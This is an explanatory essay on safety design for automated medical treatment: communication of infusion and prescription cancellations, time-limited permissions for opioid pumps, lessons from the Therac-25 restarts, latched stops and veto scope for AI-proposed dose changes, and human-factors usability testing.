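The simplest failure is a lost message. To detect this, the pump should acknowledge each command, and the workstation should sound an alarm if no acknowledgement arrives within, say, five seconds. The doctor still can't tell whether the network lost the command or the reply. The workstation can send the command again, but this is safe only if repeating it has no further effect, so commands should state the final setting. "Set the rate to 6" can arrive three times without harm, whereas "reduce the rate by 2" arriving three times would take the pump from 8 to 2.

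A delayed message can undo a stop that worked. Suppose the AI system sends "set the rate to 8" at 02:01 and the network delays it. The doctor's stop arrives first and the pump acknowledges it, but then the older command arrives and the pump speeds up. Version numbers prevent this. If the rate change is command 41 and the stop is command 42, the pump discards 41 when it arrives late. The AI system and the workstation must share one sequence of numbers, because the pump cannot determine which of two commands is newer if each sender counts separately.

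Two systems can also hold different versions of the same order for months. *CancelRx* (Chui, Brown and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which discontinued drugs accounted for 41 per cent of the differences between clinics' and pharmacies' medication lists. In another study it cites, more than 10 per cent of a community pharmacy's dispensing errors happened because a pharmacist selected a discontinued drug or dose that was still on the list. A version number would reveal the old copy only if the pharmacy's software compared it with the clinic's version number before the pharmacist dispensed the drug.

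A dose may already be in a queue when the doctor cancels it. If the pharmacy checks the order at 08:00 and the nurse gives the drug at 14:00, the check misses any cancellation in those six hours. Scanning the syringe against the current order at 13:59 reduces that gap to one minute. The recheck should come immediately before the action and use the live order instead of the label printed that morning.

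A second software agent may act on an output before or after a doctor rejects it. For example, an AI system drafts an increase in a patient's warfarin dose, and a messaging agent reads the draft and tells the patient. The doctor then rejects the draft, but the patient still has the message. The agent should check the draft's status before each step and abandon the task if a doctor has rejected it. Hiding drafts from other agents until someone approves them would be safer still. Otherwise, the first system has to record which agents read each draft so it can notify them of a rejection, and someone has to contact the patient.

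### Discontinued prescriptions that pharmacies still filled

The best-studied of these failures involves prescriptions that a pharmacy already holds. For years, most US electronic health records could automatically send a new prescription but not its cancellation. ACP Internist's *‘Discontinued’ medications a problem when using EHRs* (2013) describes a study, led by the physician Adrienne Allen, of long-term drugs for high blood pressure, clotting, diabetes and high cholesterol at one group practice in eastern Massachusetts. Of 83,902 drugs that clinicians discontinued electronically, a pharmacy dispensed 1,218 (1.5 per cent) at least once in the next 12 months. About 12 per cent of the refilled drugs caused some potential harm, according to Medical Xpress (2012).

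Chui and colleagues studied how drug cancellations were communicated to pharmacies at UW Health, a Wisconsin health system. Before October 2017, discontinuing a drug could create a task in an inbox shared by medical assistants, one of whom was supposed to phone or fax the pharmacy. Some assistants didn't know the inbox existed, and others had no time for it. As a result, the clinic's record sometimes showed a drug as discontinued when nobody had told the pharmacy.

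Some prescribers typed the instruction to stop one drug into a new prescription for another. Yang, Ward-Charlerie and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of medication therapy discontinuation orders in new electronic prescriptions*, searched 1.4 million new prescriptions for such notes. A pharmacist may read the note, but software that processes it as part of a new prescription won't cancel the old one.

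CancelRx is a standard electronic message that tells a pharmacy to cancel a prescription. It follows the same route as the prescription and carries the original order's identification number. The pharmacy's software uses the number to find the prescription, then deactivates it and notifies the prescriber. If the software finds no match, a pharmacist searches by hand and can send back a denial. In *CancelRx implementation*, researchers observed 59 discontinuations at pharmacies three months after the system's introduction. CancelRx carried 48 of them, and pharmacists had to match 4 by hand, for example when the prescription had moved to another pharmacy.

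At UW Health, Chui and colleagues compared the 12 months before CancelRx with the 12 months after. They counted a cancellation as successful if the drug was also discontinued in the pharmacy's software within 72 hours. The success rate rose immediately from 34 to 93 per cent and stayed there. Before CancelRx, cancellations took about half a day on average and sometimes several days. Afterwards, all the successful ones were completed on the same day. The 34 per cent may be too low, because the researchers had trouble matching the two sets of records from the earlier period. They also counted only cancellations that the prescriber had marked for the pharmacy's attention.

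A correct pharmacy record does not prove that the patient received no more of the drug. Sales are better evidence, and Pitts, Olson and colleagues (2023) counted them in *Pharmacy e-Prescription Dispensing Before and After CancelRx Implementation*. They studied 53,298 discontinued prescriptions for 17,451 patients, all sent to a health system's own pharmacies. In the year before CancelRx, the pharmacies sold the drug for 8.0 per cent of these prescriptions within six months of discontinuation (2,162 of 27,171). After CancelRx, the figure was 1.4 per cent (369 of 26,127). The 8.0 per cent is not directly comparable with Allen's 1.5 per cent, because her study covered only certain long-term drugs and a different follow-up period.

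The study had no comparison group, so something else could have caused the fall. But the fall was immediate and lasting, so a gradual change in prescribing is unlikely to explain it. Results might be worse at pharmacies outside the health system, since CancelRx works only if both the clinic and the pharmacy have switched it on.

The clinic's software sent CancelRx messages for 85.9 per cent of the discontinued prescriptions, which left 3,684 without one. Healio's *CancelRx linked to ‘immediate, persistent’ reduction in medication dispensing* (2023) reports that the researchers thought these missing messages probably caused most of the remaining sales. If pharmacies sold 8.0 per cent of those 3,684 drugs, as they had before CancelRx, the missing messages would account for about 293 of the 369 sales, which supports the researchers' explanation. Making sure that the software sends every cancellation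 would therefore prevent more of these sales than improving the matching at the pharmacy.

A small trial can easily miss this problem. In the pilot, sales after discontinuation fell from about 10 per cent to none, according to Pitts in an article by Surescripts, the company whose network carries the messages.

Prescribers also need to see whether a cancellation has succeeded. In Healthie's *E-Rx*, a prescribing product, the drug moves to the inactive list with the status "Cancel Requested" before the pharmacy replies. A doctor who glances at the list may assume the cancellation is complete, but the pharmacy can still deny the request if it has already filled the prescription. OP's *eRx Cancel and Change FAQs*, a help page for another product, tells users to expect a reply in 24 to 48 hours. That is soon enough for most cholesterol drugs, but if a patient on a blood thinner has started bleeding,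 the doctor should phone both the pharmacy and the patient, who may still have tablets at home.

Pharmacists at UW Health saw each matched cancellation on their screen with a button to remove it from the queue, and at first they were unsure whether clicking the button cancelled the prescription. The software had already cancelled the prescription and locked it against sale, and they could not undo this. Many of them wanted the message to include the reason for the cancellation, which would also help them spot a mistaken one.

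The second phase of Utah's prescribing pilot would depend on the same kind of message to cancel an unsafe renewal before the patient collected the tablets. Measuring how often reviewers disagree with the software does not show how often their cancellations arrive in time.

### Infusions that continue after the order ends

A discontinued infusion order can fail to reach the pump in much the same way. King, Arney and colleagues (2010) explain in *Prototyping Closed Loop Physiologic Control With the Medical Device Coordination Framework* that US regulation restricted data to flowing one way, from devices to displays and records. In some simple cases, a record could send a patient's name to a device, but a clinician had to confirm it on the device's screen. Many hospitals have since connected their pumps to the record more closely, but a nurse generally still has to start and stop the infusion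 at the pump. This prevents a faulty remote command from changing treatment, but it also means the drug keeps running after a doctor discontinues the order, until a nurse finds out and stops the pump at the bedside.

It is hard to tell how often this happens, because a count of infusions with no recorded order would also include those that a doctor ordered aloud and nobody wrote down.

One-way communication from the pump is enough to catch many of these cases. If the pump reports what it is delivering, the hospital's software can compare that with the current orders and alert a nurse when an infusion has no matching order. The nurse then decides whether to stop the infusion, because with noradrenaline, for example, the mistake may well be the missing order rather than the infusion.

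### Permission that runs out

If a pump must acknowledge each stop command, staff can tell when one has been lost, but the drug keeps flowing until someone responds. Researchers working on opioid pumps have proposed a design in which the pump stops by itself if messages stop arriving.

The pumps are for patient-controlled analgesia, in which patients press a button to give themselves extra pain relief. Many also deliver a steady background flow. The pump limits the number of doses, but a patient can still receive an overdose if someone programs it wrongly, loads the wrong concentration or presses the button for them. King and colleagues note that nurses following the usual standards check breathing every four hours, too rarely to catch an overdose that develops in minutes.

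In the proposed safety interlock, a supervising computer reads the patient's blood oxygen and stops the pump when the level falls. It can also read exhaled carbon dioxide, which King and colleagues describe as a more reliable sign of failing breathing. If the computer relied on sending a stop command when it detected trouble, the network could lose the command and the pump would keep running.

Mangharam and Pappas therefore have the supervisor send the pump permission to run for a limited time. *A Safety Argument Strategy for PCA Closed-Loop Systems* (Feng, King and colleagues, 2014) calls each permission a ticket. The supervisor keeps issuing tickets while the readings are good, and can stop the pump if the patient's oxygen falls. If the network fails, no new ticket arrives, and the pump stops when the current one expires. *Model-Driven Safety Analysis of Closed-Loop Medical Systems* covers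 the mathematical verification of this kind of interlock.

Suppose the pump delivers 6 millilitres an hour and each ticket lasts 30 seconds. The most that can flow after contact is lost is

6 mL per hour × 30 seconds ÷ 3,600 seconds per hour = 0.05 mL,

or about one drop. This covers only the background flow. If the patient could also press the button in those 30 seconds and receive a full millilitre, the total would be 21 times as large, so Feng and colleagues' tickets limit the extra doses too. The 30 seconds must also run from the time the supervisor issued the ticket. If a ticket spent 20 seconds in the network and the pump started counting on arrival, the pump could run for 50 seconds on one decision.

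Shorter tickets let less drug through but cause more needless stops. Suppose the supervisor sends a new ticket every 10 seconds, the pump stops only if three in a row go missing, and the network loses one message in 100 at random. The chance of losing three in a row is then one in a million, so at 8,640 messages a day the pump would stop needlessly about once in four months of continuous use. Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, which would make these stops more frequent.

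Feng and colleagues argue that the interlock makes an overdose no more likely than with an ordinary pump. A ticket cannot start an infusion or raise its rate, so even a ticket based on a false oxygen reading leaves the patient no worse off than a pump with no supervisor would. The argument depends on the nurses behaving as before. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that nurses who trust the interlock might check the patient less often or treat pain more aggressively, and they rely on training and a dependable alarm to prevent this. The argument also covers only overdose, not the pain that returns when the pump stops needlessly.

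Stopping the pump does not immediately end the danger. King and colleagues report that an intravenous opioid depresses breathing most strongly 5 to 10 minutes after it is given. The 10 seconds that Mangharam and Pappas allow for the patient's response covers only the start of the effect. A supervisor that waited until the patient's oxygen was dangerously low would stop the pump while the effect of the last dose was still increasing. It has to stop the pump earlier and call a nurse at the same time.

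At least one product on the market has a related safeguard. A brochure from the pump maker BD describes a function that pauses the opioid when the patient's breathing rate falls below a limit set by the hospital. But the function does not activate unless someone has attached and started a monitor, according to a nursing guide from CHI Saint Joseph Health. A missing monitor leaves the patient without this protection, whereas a pump that needed tickets would not run without a ticket.

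### Why the same rule would be dangerous for noradrenaline

A patient can go without an opioid for a while, but if a noradrenaline pump stopped whenever it lost contact, the patient's blood pressure could collapse. At the rate calculated above, an intensive care unit with 20 such pumps would have a needless stop about every six days. A failure of the whole network would stop all 20 at once.

Mangharam and Pappas describe a similar difficulty with automatic control of blood glucose. Both high and low glucose are harmful, so they conclude that there is "no trivial fail-safe mode". The same is true of noradrenaline, which acts faster.

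A time limit can still help if it applies to the right thing. King and colleagues cite the death of a patient whose anaesthetist switched off the ventilator for an X-ray, became distracted and forgot to switch it back on. The danger was in leaving the ventilator off, so it should have allowed a pause of only a few seconds. With noradrenaline, the limit should apply to the AI system's authority to change the infusion rate.

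| Treatment | What needs fresh permission | What happens if no message arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Opioid infusion | Delivering the drug | Delivery stops and an alarm sounds |
| Ventilator paused for an X-ray | Remaining paused | Breaths resume |
| Noradrenaline infusion | Changing the rate automatically | The rate stays the same and an alarm sounds |

With this arrangement, a lost stop message matters less if the whole connection has failed, because the AI system's permission to control the pump expires within 30 seconds anyway. If only the doctor's message is lost, that permission keeps renewing. The workstation must then report that the pump has not acknowledged the stop, and the doctor should ask the nurse to press stop at the bedside.

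The held rate may still be wrong, as it was in the 02:02 handover, so a nurse has to respond to the alarm. The pump has to trigger the alarm itself, because a workstation that has lost contact with the pump can't. The workstation should replace the current rate with the last known rate and its time, such as "8 ml an hour at 02:01, pump not responding", so that the doctor doesn't mistake an old reading for a current one.

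## Preventing restart without authorisation

A machine can stop correctly and then start again before anyone has dealt with the reason it stopped. The best-documented medical example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. In at least three of those cases, the machine shut off its beam and the operator turned it back on by pressing a single key.

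### The Therac-25's "proceed" key

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes two kinds of shutdown. After a "treatment suspend", the operator had to reset the whole machine. After a "treatment pause", the operator could press P, for "proceed", to continue treatment with the old settings. The machine allowed this up to five times before it forced a suspend. The type of shutdown depended on the fault the software detected, so if the designers had misclassified a fault as minor, the operator could resume treatment with the P key alone.

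Operators pressed that key often. One therapist reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days. Many error messages gave only a number from 1 to 64, which the manual did not explain. An operator involved in one accident testified that her training had left her thinking an overdose was virtually impossible.

In July 1985, in Hamilton, Ontario, a radiation therapy machine paused five seconds into a patient's treatment for cervical cancer and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed P to resume, and the machine paused again with the same message. After the fifth attempt it suspended treatment, and a technician found nothing wrong with it. A technician from the manufacturer later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment. If the five attempts delivered equal amounts, each gave her 13 to 17 times a normal dose.

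The operator had continued because the screen indicated that no radiation had reached the patient. But a concentrated beam could overwhelm the machine's detectors, which then registered far too little radiation. Like the doctor who sees a false pressure of 61, the operator could not tell from the display that the reading was wrong.

That November, Canada's radiation regulator asked the manufacturer, AECL, to make dose-rate faults suspend treatment, which would have removed the option of pressing P. AECL instead reduced the permitted retries from five to three. If the machine at Hamilton had suspended treatment after three attempts, the patient would still have received roughly 8,000 to 10,000 rads.

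The lower limit could not have helped in two later accidents, because one press was enough to give a second overdose. In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, a patient felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the operator pressed P. She could not see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. In Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, a patient due to receive 86 rads probably got 4,000 to 5,000 from the first attempt and as much again from the second. Both men died of complications from their overdoses.

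In December 1986, FDA insisted that faults in the dose-measuring system suspend treatment, and AECL changed its plan accordingly, but the clinics did not yet have the new software when the Yakima accident happened. Under the final plan of July 1987, every interruption related to dose measurement suspended treatment, and operators had to re-enter all the settings before they could restart. The plan also added an independent circuit that cut off the beam after a single dangerous pulse.

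That circuit was at least as important as the restart rule, because a lasting stop prevents a second overdose but not the first. In April 1986 the same operator in Tyler heard a loud noise from the treatment room and ran in instead of pressing P, but her patient died three weeks later from the single exposure.

Re-entering settings is also a weak check if it becomes a reflex. Before AECL installed the first machine, operators complained that typing in the treatment plan took too long, so the company let them copy existing values by pressing the return key. In *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book on system safety, Leveson considers it unrealistic to have expected operators to check each value before pressing the key. Their complaint was understandable, because if a full reset took five minutes, 40 faults in a day would have taken up more than three hours of a clinic's time. A manufacturer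 that wants staff to take restarts seriously has to remove most needless stops.

### The rule for machinery

Engineers who design industrial machines treat releasing a stop and starting the machine as separate actions. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the emergency-stop standard ISO 13850, requires an emergency stop to remain in force until a person deliberately resets it. Until then, no start command may have any effect on the stopped operations. The reset itself must not start the machine. The European Union (2026) has the same rule in its Machinery Regulation, under which releasing an emergency stop may "only permit restarting".

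ISO 13850 also requires that nobody has to think through the consequences before pressing the button. A noradrenaline system can meet this requirement only if its stop leaves the drug running. The European regulation allows a stop to leave the power on for operational reasons, but the machine must then monitor and maintain the stopped condition. The equivalent for the infusion is to keep checking that the pump is holding its rate and that no automatic command has changed it.

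These rules are for machinery in general and do not cover what happens to a patient during a stop. The patient may have bled, recovered or received other drugs before the restart. FDA's guidance on closed-loop devices fills part of this gap by recommending entrance criteria, meaning information about the patient that the device must have before it begins automatic control. If automatic control is to resume after manual treatment, the device should prompt the user to enter what treatment they gave.

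### A latched stop for the infusion

A latched stop stays in force until an authorised person deliberately lifts it. Designers can specify one as a state machine, which lists the conditions a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. The noradrenaline system needs four states: running, stopping, stopped, and awaiting authorisation.

| Change of state | Who or what can cause it | What it requires |
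|---|---|---|
| Running to stopping | Anyone caring for the patient, or a fault the device detects | One press, with no questions |
| Stopping to stopped | The pump | Confirmation that automatic control is off and that the measured delivery matches the held rate |
| Stopped to awaiting authorisation | A clinician caring for the patient | A record of what was wrong and what they did about it |
| Awaiting authorisation to running | Someone qualified to restart the system, at the bedside | Fresh information about the patient, then a separate press of "start" |
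| Awaiting authorisation to stopped | Anyone, or a ten-minute timer | Nothing |

The table has no direct route from "stopping" or "stopped" to "running". If the pump never confirms the stop, the system stays in "stopping" and sounds an alarm, because nobody should restart a pump without knowing what it is doing. The only timer in the table returns the system to "stopped". Engineers can check mathematically that the finished software has no route to "running" that is missing from the table.

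A nurse who is qualified to restart the system can take the last two steps, clearing the alarm and starting the controller, alone, even at night. The steps are separate so that clearing the alarm cannot also start the controller. On the Therac-25, pressing P could do both.

The European regulation says that when a machine has several control positions, using one must lock out the others, except for their stop controls. The infusion pump could follow a similar rule, accepting a stop command from its keypad or any workstation but a start command only from the keypad, where the person pressing the button can see the sensor, the patient and the pump.

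The FDA recommends logging every mode change, the number of clinician interventions and all inputs to the user interface. Therac-25 users asked AECL for a printed record of this kind, and the company replied that the machine had too little memory. Leveson and Turner point out that without such records, investigators cannot tell whether a sensor gave a false reading, the software issued a wrong command or the machine failed to carry out a correct one. For each change of state, the noradrenaline system should record who caused it and from where, the time, the pressure reading, the pump rate and the software version. It should also record every automatic command that the pump discarded while stopped, because a stream of discarded commands would show that another part of the system did not register the stop.

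### What to establish before restarting

If staff had to re-enter everything, they would probably do it as automatically as they pressed the return key. Three questions would be enough for the infusion, and the screen should leave the answers blank instead of filling in the previous ones.

Before a restart, the most important information for the system to request is a blood pressure reading taken independently of the suspect sensor. In the lowered-bed case, a nurse who enters an arm-cuff reading of 69 while the sensor still shows 61 finds the fault before restarting. The system should also ask for the target pressure, because the doctors may have changed it while the system was stopped.

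The last question, the one FDA recommends, is about treatment given by hand. The pump records its own rate, but not a fluid drip or a syringe of another drug that a doctor gave at the bedside. For example, suppose someone switches off their insulin pump's automatic control and injects 5 units with a pen. Half an hour later their glucose is still high, because most of the injected insulin has yet to act. If they switch the controller back on without entering the 5 units, it will respond to the high reading with more insulin, and their glucose may fall dangerously low a few hours later.

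A restart can follow the correct procedure and still be a mistake. After the first accident in Tyler, two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the error. An independent firm ruled out an electrical fault, and the hospital's physicist found the dose calibration satisfactory. The centre put the machine back into service on 7 April 1986, and a second patient received a fatal overdose on 11 April.

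A failed attempt to reproduce an intermittent fault is weak evidence that the fault is gone. Suppose there was an even chance that the machine had caused the first injury, and that a day of tests would have reproduced such a fault one time in five. After a day without a result, the chance that the machine was to blame falls only from 50 to 44 per cent:

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.44.

That is far from the 5 per cent that would justify a restart if a wrong restart did 20 times as much harm as a needless delay. After the second accident, the physicist worked with the operator until they could produce the error at will by editing the prescription as quickly as the operator did. Finding a cause that can be switched on and off is much better evidence. The nurse has this kind of evidence when she raises or lowers the sensor and sees the reading change by 8 mmHg.

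### Hidden routes back to automatic control

Under the emergency-stop standard, an emergency stop does not count as protection against unexpected start-up. A separate standard, ISO 14118 (*Safety of machinery*, 2017), covers unexpected start-up, which it defines as a start-up that puts people at risk because they did not expect it. The causes it lists include control-system failures, someone touching a start control or sensor at the wrong moment, and power returning after an interruption. Clinical software can also restart unexpectedly for several other reasons.

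If a workstation restarts in automatic mode by default, a power cut cancels the nurse's veto. The pump may have kept running on its battery, so nothing at the bedside would look different. The pump should therefore record the veto in its own memory, in a form that survives a loss of power. If that record is missing or damaged when the pump starts up, the pump should treat automatic control as stopped.

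Version numbers let a pump discard a delayed command that is older than the stop. But an AI system that lost contact and never received notice of the stop may keep calculating new commands. Suppose the nurse's stop is command 42. When the network returns, the AI system sends command 43, "set the rate to 8", which passes the version check because it is newer than the stop. While the stop is in force, the pump must therefore discard every automatic command, whatever its number. After an authorised restart, it should accept only commands that the system calculated after the restart.

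A software update can reset a device to its factory settings or replace its list of states with one that has no equivalent of "stopped". The installer should carry the stop over, or leave automatic control off if it can't. A restart after an update still needs authorisation, because staff may assume the manufacturer has fixed the problem. The European Union requires machinery to identify its safety software at all times and to collect evidence of any modification, which would at least show that the software had changed between the stop and a restart.

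The reason for the stop should still be on the screen when the next shift arrives, beside a status such as "waiting for a start command", which ISO's start-up standard suggests. If the patient moves to another ward and a new pump, the stop has to apply to the new pump, and it should not carry over to the next patient who uses the old one.

**Timers.** When a ten-minute pause runs out, the device should remind the nurse that automatic control is off and leave it off.

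### When the system proposes the same thing again

A rejected proposal may come back at the system's next calculation. Suppose a nurse refuses an increase from 6 to 8 millilitres an hour because the patient's fingers have turned white, a sign that noradrenaline is cutting off their blood supply. The system has no data on fingers. If it proposes an increase every five minutes, staff have to refuse it 12 times in the next hour. If they approve by mistake one time in 20, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one increase gets through is

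1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46.

If the system acts after 60 seconds unless someone stops it, and 22 per cent of refusals come too late, the chance is about 95 per cent. A nurse who remembers the fingers will do better, but the colleague covering her break may not know about them.

To prevent this, a veto needs a scope and a duration.

| What the veto covers | Example | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| This output | Refuse the rate of 8 | At the next proposal |
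| This kind of output for this patient | No increases above 6 | After a set time or on new evidence, when the system may ask again |
| All outputs for this patient | Stop automatic adjustment | When an authorised person restarts it |
| All patients on this system | Take the system out of use | When the hospital has found and fixed the cause |

The second row is the best default for a refused increase. The scope should cover every rate above 6, because otherwise the system could propose 7.9 or reach 8 in small steps. It should still allow decreases, which the nurse has no reason to refuse, and leave the alarms on, because a nurse who has refused more noradrenaline still needs a warning if the pressure drops to 50.

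The length of the veto is a compromise, because clinicians also refuse many safe outputs, as the doctors in the Imperial College simulation did. If every such refusal blocked increases for a whole shift, some patients would spend hours with low blood pressure. Thirty minutes might be reasonable for noradrenaline. After that, the system could propose an increase again but not make one without approval, even if it normally acts unless a clinician stops it.

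Evidence could reopen the question sooner if it adds new information. Another reading of 61 from the same sensor adds almost nothing, and neither does a second AI model that produces the same recommendation from the same data. An arm-cuff pressure of 54 suggests that the low pressure is more dangerous than it seemed when the nurse refused, though it gives no information about the fingers. The screen should show both facts together, for example "Increase refused at 02:01: fingers white. Cuff pressure now 54", and leave the decision to a person.

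The same approach suits slower systems. If a doctor reviewing an AI-drafted prescription renewal refuses it because a kidney test is missing, the patient could ask the chatbot again the next day and get a different reviewer. The refusal should block renewal of that drug for that patient until the test result arrives, and the doctor who refused is best placed to specify what result is needed.

A veto can also be too narrow. In Hamilton and Tyler, the fault was in the machine, but the stop applied to only one treatment. After the machine in Hamilton suspended treatment, the clinic treated six more patients on it the same day. After the first accident in Tyler, staff used the machine for the rest of the day.

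### When a device should resume by itself

Some stops are safer if they end automatically. Certain insulin pumps suspend delivery when the user's glucose is low or falling towards a low level, then resume once it recovers or after a maximum time, typically two hours. These suspensions often happen at night. If the pump needed permission to resume, the user might sleep until morning without insulin, and people with type 1 diabetes can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, after several hours without it.

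A silenced alarm should usually resume on its own, because a nurse who silences a monitor while clearing a patient's airway could easily forget to turn the sound back on. IEC 60601-1-8, the alarm standard that FDA recommends, distinguishes pausing an alarm sound for a limited time from switching it off indefinitely. Since the alarm is a safeguard, letting it restart after a pause is the more cautious choice.

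The European machinery rules leave room for such cases. A machine in automatic mode may restart after a stoppage without anyone's intervention if this does not create a hazard. For a treatment, both choices usually carry some risk. If p is the chance that the reason for the stop still applies, resuming automatically is safer when

p × harm of resuming wrongly < (1 − p) × harm of staying stopped needlessly.

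For a sleeping insulin user the two harms might be about equal, so p need only be below 50 per cent, not 5.

A device can estimate p only if it can measure the reason for the stop. An insulin pump that stopped because glucose was 3.5 millimoles per litre can detect when glucose has risen to 6. The noradrenaline system never detected that the sensor was too high, so it cannot detect whether anyone has moved the sensor.

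| Reason for the stop | Can the device tell when it has passed? | Cost of staying stopped | How to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low glucose | Usually | Possible ketoacidosis | Automatically |
| Nurse silences an alarm | Not needed, because the alarm is a safeguard | A missed emergency | Automatically |
| Network fails for 40 seconds | Yes | Pump rate does not follow the patient's needs | Automatically, if nobody has intervened |
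| Nurse distrusts the pressure reading | No | Nurse adjusts the pump by hand | With authorisation |
| Radiotherapy dose fault | No, because the detectors may be wrong | A delayed session | With authorisation |

The condition in the network row matters because a nurse who changes the pump rate by hand during the 40 seconds has taken over the treatment. The system should then treat the interruption as a latched stop, so that it does not resume control when the network returns.

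A device may need different restart rules depending on whether it stopped itself or the user stopped it. If an insulin pump suspends itself because of a low glucose reading, it can resume when the reading recovers. If the user suspends it because they feel shaky while the sensor reads 10 mmol/L, a later reading of 10 is no evidence that they were wrong. The pump should stay off and sound a reminder at intervals, loud enough to wake them, until they measure their glucose another way and decide whether to restart it.

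## Human-factors standards and the usability test

A latched stop cannot protect a patient if the nurse presses the wrong button or never suspects a problem. Manufacturers can find some of these failures before a device reaches a ward by watching nurses use it. Human factors engineering, or usability engineering, means designing equipment around what people can and cannot do.

The international standard IEC 62366-1, *Medical Devices*, sets out a process for analysing, developing and evaluating a device's usability as it relates to safety. FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) describes a similar process in detail. The agency revised this guidance in August 2026, mainly to align its terms with international standards. The revision did not fundamentally change what the agency expects of usability tests, according to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark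 Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026).

### From a list of tasks to a list of errors

The manufacturer first lists everything users have to do with the device, then picks out the critical tasks, which could cause serious harm if someone does them wrongly or not at all. FDA recommends judging use errors by the severity of the harm they could cause, because the probability of a use error is very hard to determine.

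For each task, analysts consider what a user might fail to see, misunderstand or do wrong. They can start from a task and work out what harm an error would cause (failure mode and effects analysis), or start from a harm and work back to its causes (fault tree analysis). For a nurse stopping the noradrenaline system, the analysis might look like this.

| Critical task | Possible use error | Possible design change |
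|---|---|---|
| Notice that the rate has changed | Nurse is busy with another patient | Sound a tone for large changes |
| Judge whether the change is right | Nurse believes the false pressure of 61 | Show that the bed has moved since someone last levelled the sensor |
| Stop automatic control | Nurse presses the pump's own stop key and halts the drug | Separate the two controls and label one "Automatic control off, drug continues" |
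| Check that it has stopped | Nurse reads "stop requested" as "stopped" | Show "Stopping" until the pump confirms |
| Set a safe rate | Nurse types 6 but does not confirm it, so the pump stays at 8 | Sound an alarm if nobody confirms the new rate |

The last error resembles one of FDA's hypothetical examples, in which a user enters new settings without confirming them and does not notice when the device goes back to the old ones.

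The list depends on the manufacturer's idea of correct use. FDA defines a use error as an action, or a failure to act, that differs from what the manufacturer expected, produces a result the user did not expect and could cause harm. A doctor who approves a rate of 8 because the screen shows 61 may be doing what the manufacturer expected. The analysis could therefore miss the lowered-bed case unless someone has listed "re-level the sensor after moving the bed" as a task.

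A manufacturer would have a weak argument for classifying a nurse's approval of unread proposals as abnormal use, whose risks IEC's process does not assess or reduce. Research Collective, a consultancy, reports that FDA's revised guidance defines abnormal use as a deliberate violation of normal use that the manufacturer has no further reasonable way to control through the interface. Anyone can foresee that a person with 288 proposals to answer in a shift will stop reading some of them, and FDA, in its closed-loop guidance, tells manufacturers to consider complacency as a source of use errors.

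Analysts also fail to predict many errors, so manufacturers try out prototypes on users during development. In a cognitive walk-through, for example, users describe their thoughts as a researcher guides them through using the device. Company employees can take part at this stage, though they may know the product too well to be confused by it.

### Why vigilance is a weak safeguard

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, ranks three kinds of risk control. The best is a design that removes the hazard. If the manufacturer fixes the pressure sensor to the patient's upper arm, level with the heart, the sensor moves with the patient, and lowering the bed doesn't cause a false reading.

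Protective measures in the device come next, such as a height detector that blocks automatic increases after the bed moves, until a nurse has re-levelled the sensor. Information, such as a warning in the manual or a training session, comes last. FDA explains that information is less effective because the manual may be out of reach when the user needs it, and people forget their training.

A stop button does nothing until someone decides to press it. If the device detects no fault and sounds no alarm, that decision depends on what the nurse notices and remembers. This kind of veto therefore belongs in the weakest group of risk controls, not among protective measures, however well the manufacturer has built the button. It is weaker still when errors are rare, because people then tend to miss a larger share of them.

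FDA lists automating an error-prone manual task as an example of safe design. An automatic infusion prevents a nurse from typing 80 instead of 8, but it also gives the nurse a new task, watching a machine that is nearly always right. A manufacturer that takes credit for removing the typing errors should also count the errors people make while supervising the machine.

Under FDA's closed-loop guidance, a manufacturer whose labelling tells users to recognise an emerging danger and intervene should provide human-factors test results showing that relying on users is an adequate risk control. For example, a manufacturer whose labelling says "the clinician must verify every change" should provide evidence that clinicians can do so.

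### A test for the blood-pressure infusion

That evidence usually comes from a usability validation test, in which representative users perform the critical tasks on the finished device. One test for the noradrenaline system could recreate the 02:00 handover.

The participants would be 15 intensive care nurses, the minimum FDA generally recommends for each distinct group of users. They should live in the United States and not work for the manufacturer. Some should be new to intensive care, because testing only senior nurses would make the device look safer than it is. Doctors use a different screen for different tasks, so they need their own test with at least 15 participants.

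Each nurse receives the training a hospital would really give, perhaps 45 minutes, and comes back a week later for the test. FDA advises against testing people immediately after training because they forget some of it over time. An hour's break is sometimes enough, but a day or more is appropriate if forgetting could cause harm. Nurses on a ward may go months without needing to stop the system, so even a week's gap makes for a fairly easy test.

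The test takes place in a dimly lit room with two mannequins and a real pump. A computer model of the first patient calculates blood pressure from the drug the pump delivers, so a wrong decision has a realistic effect. The system changes the infusion rate every five minutes for 90 minutes, and all 18 changes are sensible.

Then the second patient's ventilator alarm sounds. While the nurse deals with it, an actor playing a healthcare assistant lowers the first patient's bed. The pressure reading falls, an actor playing the doctor approves an increase from 6 to 8 millilitres an hour, and the pump speeds up. The phone rings with a laboratory result for the second patient. The nurse sees an ordinary rate that fits the reading on the monitor. A jump to 80 would be much easier to catch, so it would be a poor test of how nurses handle a plausible mistake.

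Nobody asks the nurse to think aloud or to consult the manual. FDA rules out both because they would change how people behave.

The manufacturer must define success before the test begins. Here, a nurse succeeds by finding the misplaced sensor and bringing the model patient's true pressure back to within 5 mmHg of the target within ten minutes of the pump speeding up. FDA advises timing a task only if speed matters clinically, as it does for this drug. Success should not require pressing stop, because a nurse who re-levels the sensor and lets the system turn the pump down has also protected the patient.

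Every nurse still has to show that they can use the stop. In a second scenario, a doctor phones and asks the nurse to switch off automatic control. To succeed, the nurse must switch it off without halting the drug, wait for the pump's confirmation and confirm the rate it is holding. This scenario has to come second because practising the stop would put the nurse on alert during the first. If all 15 nurses can stop the system when asked but only 9 find the sensor, the manufacturer knows that a better button would not solve the problem.

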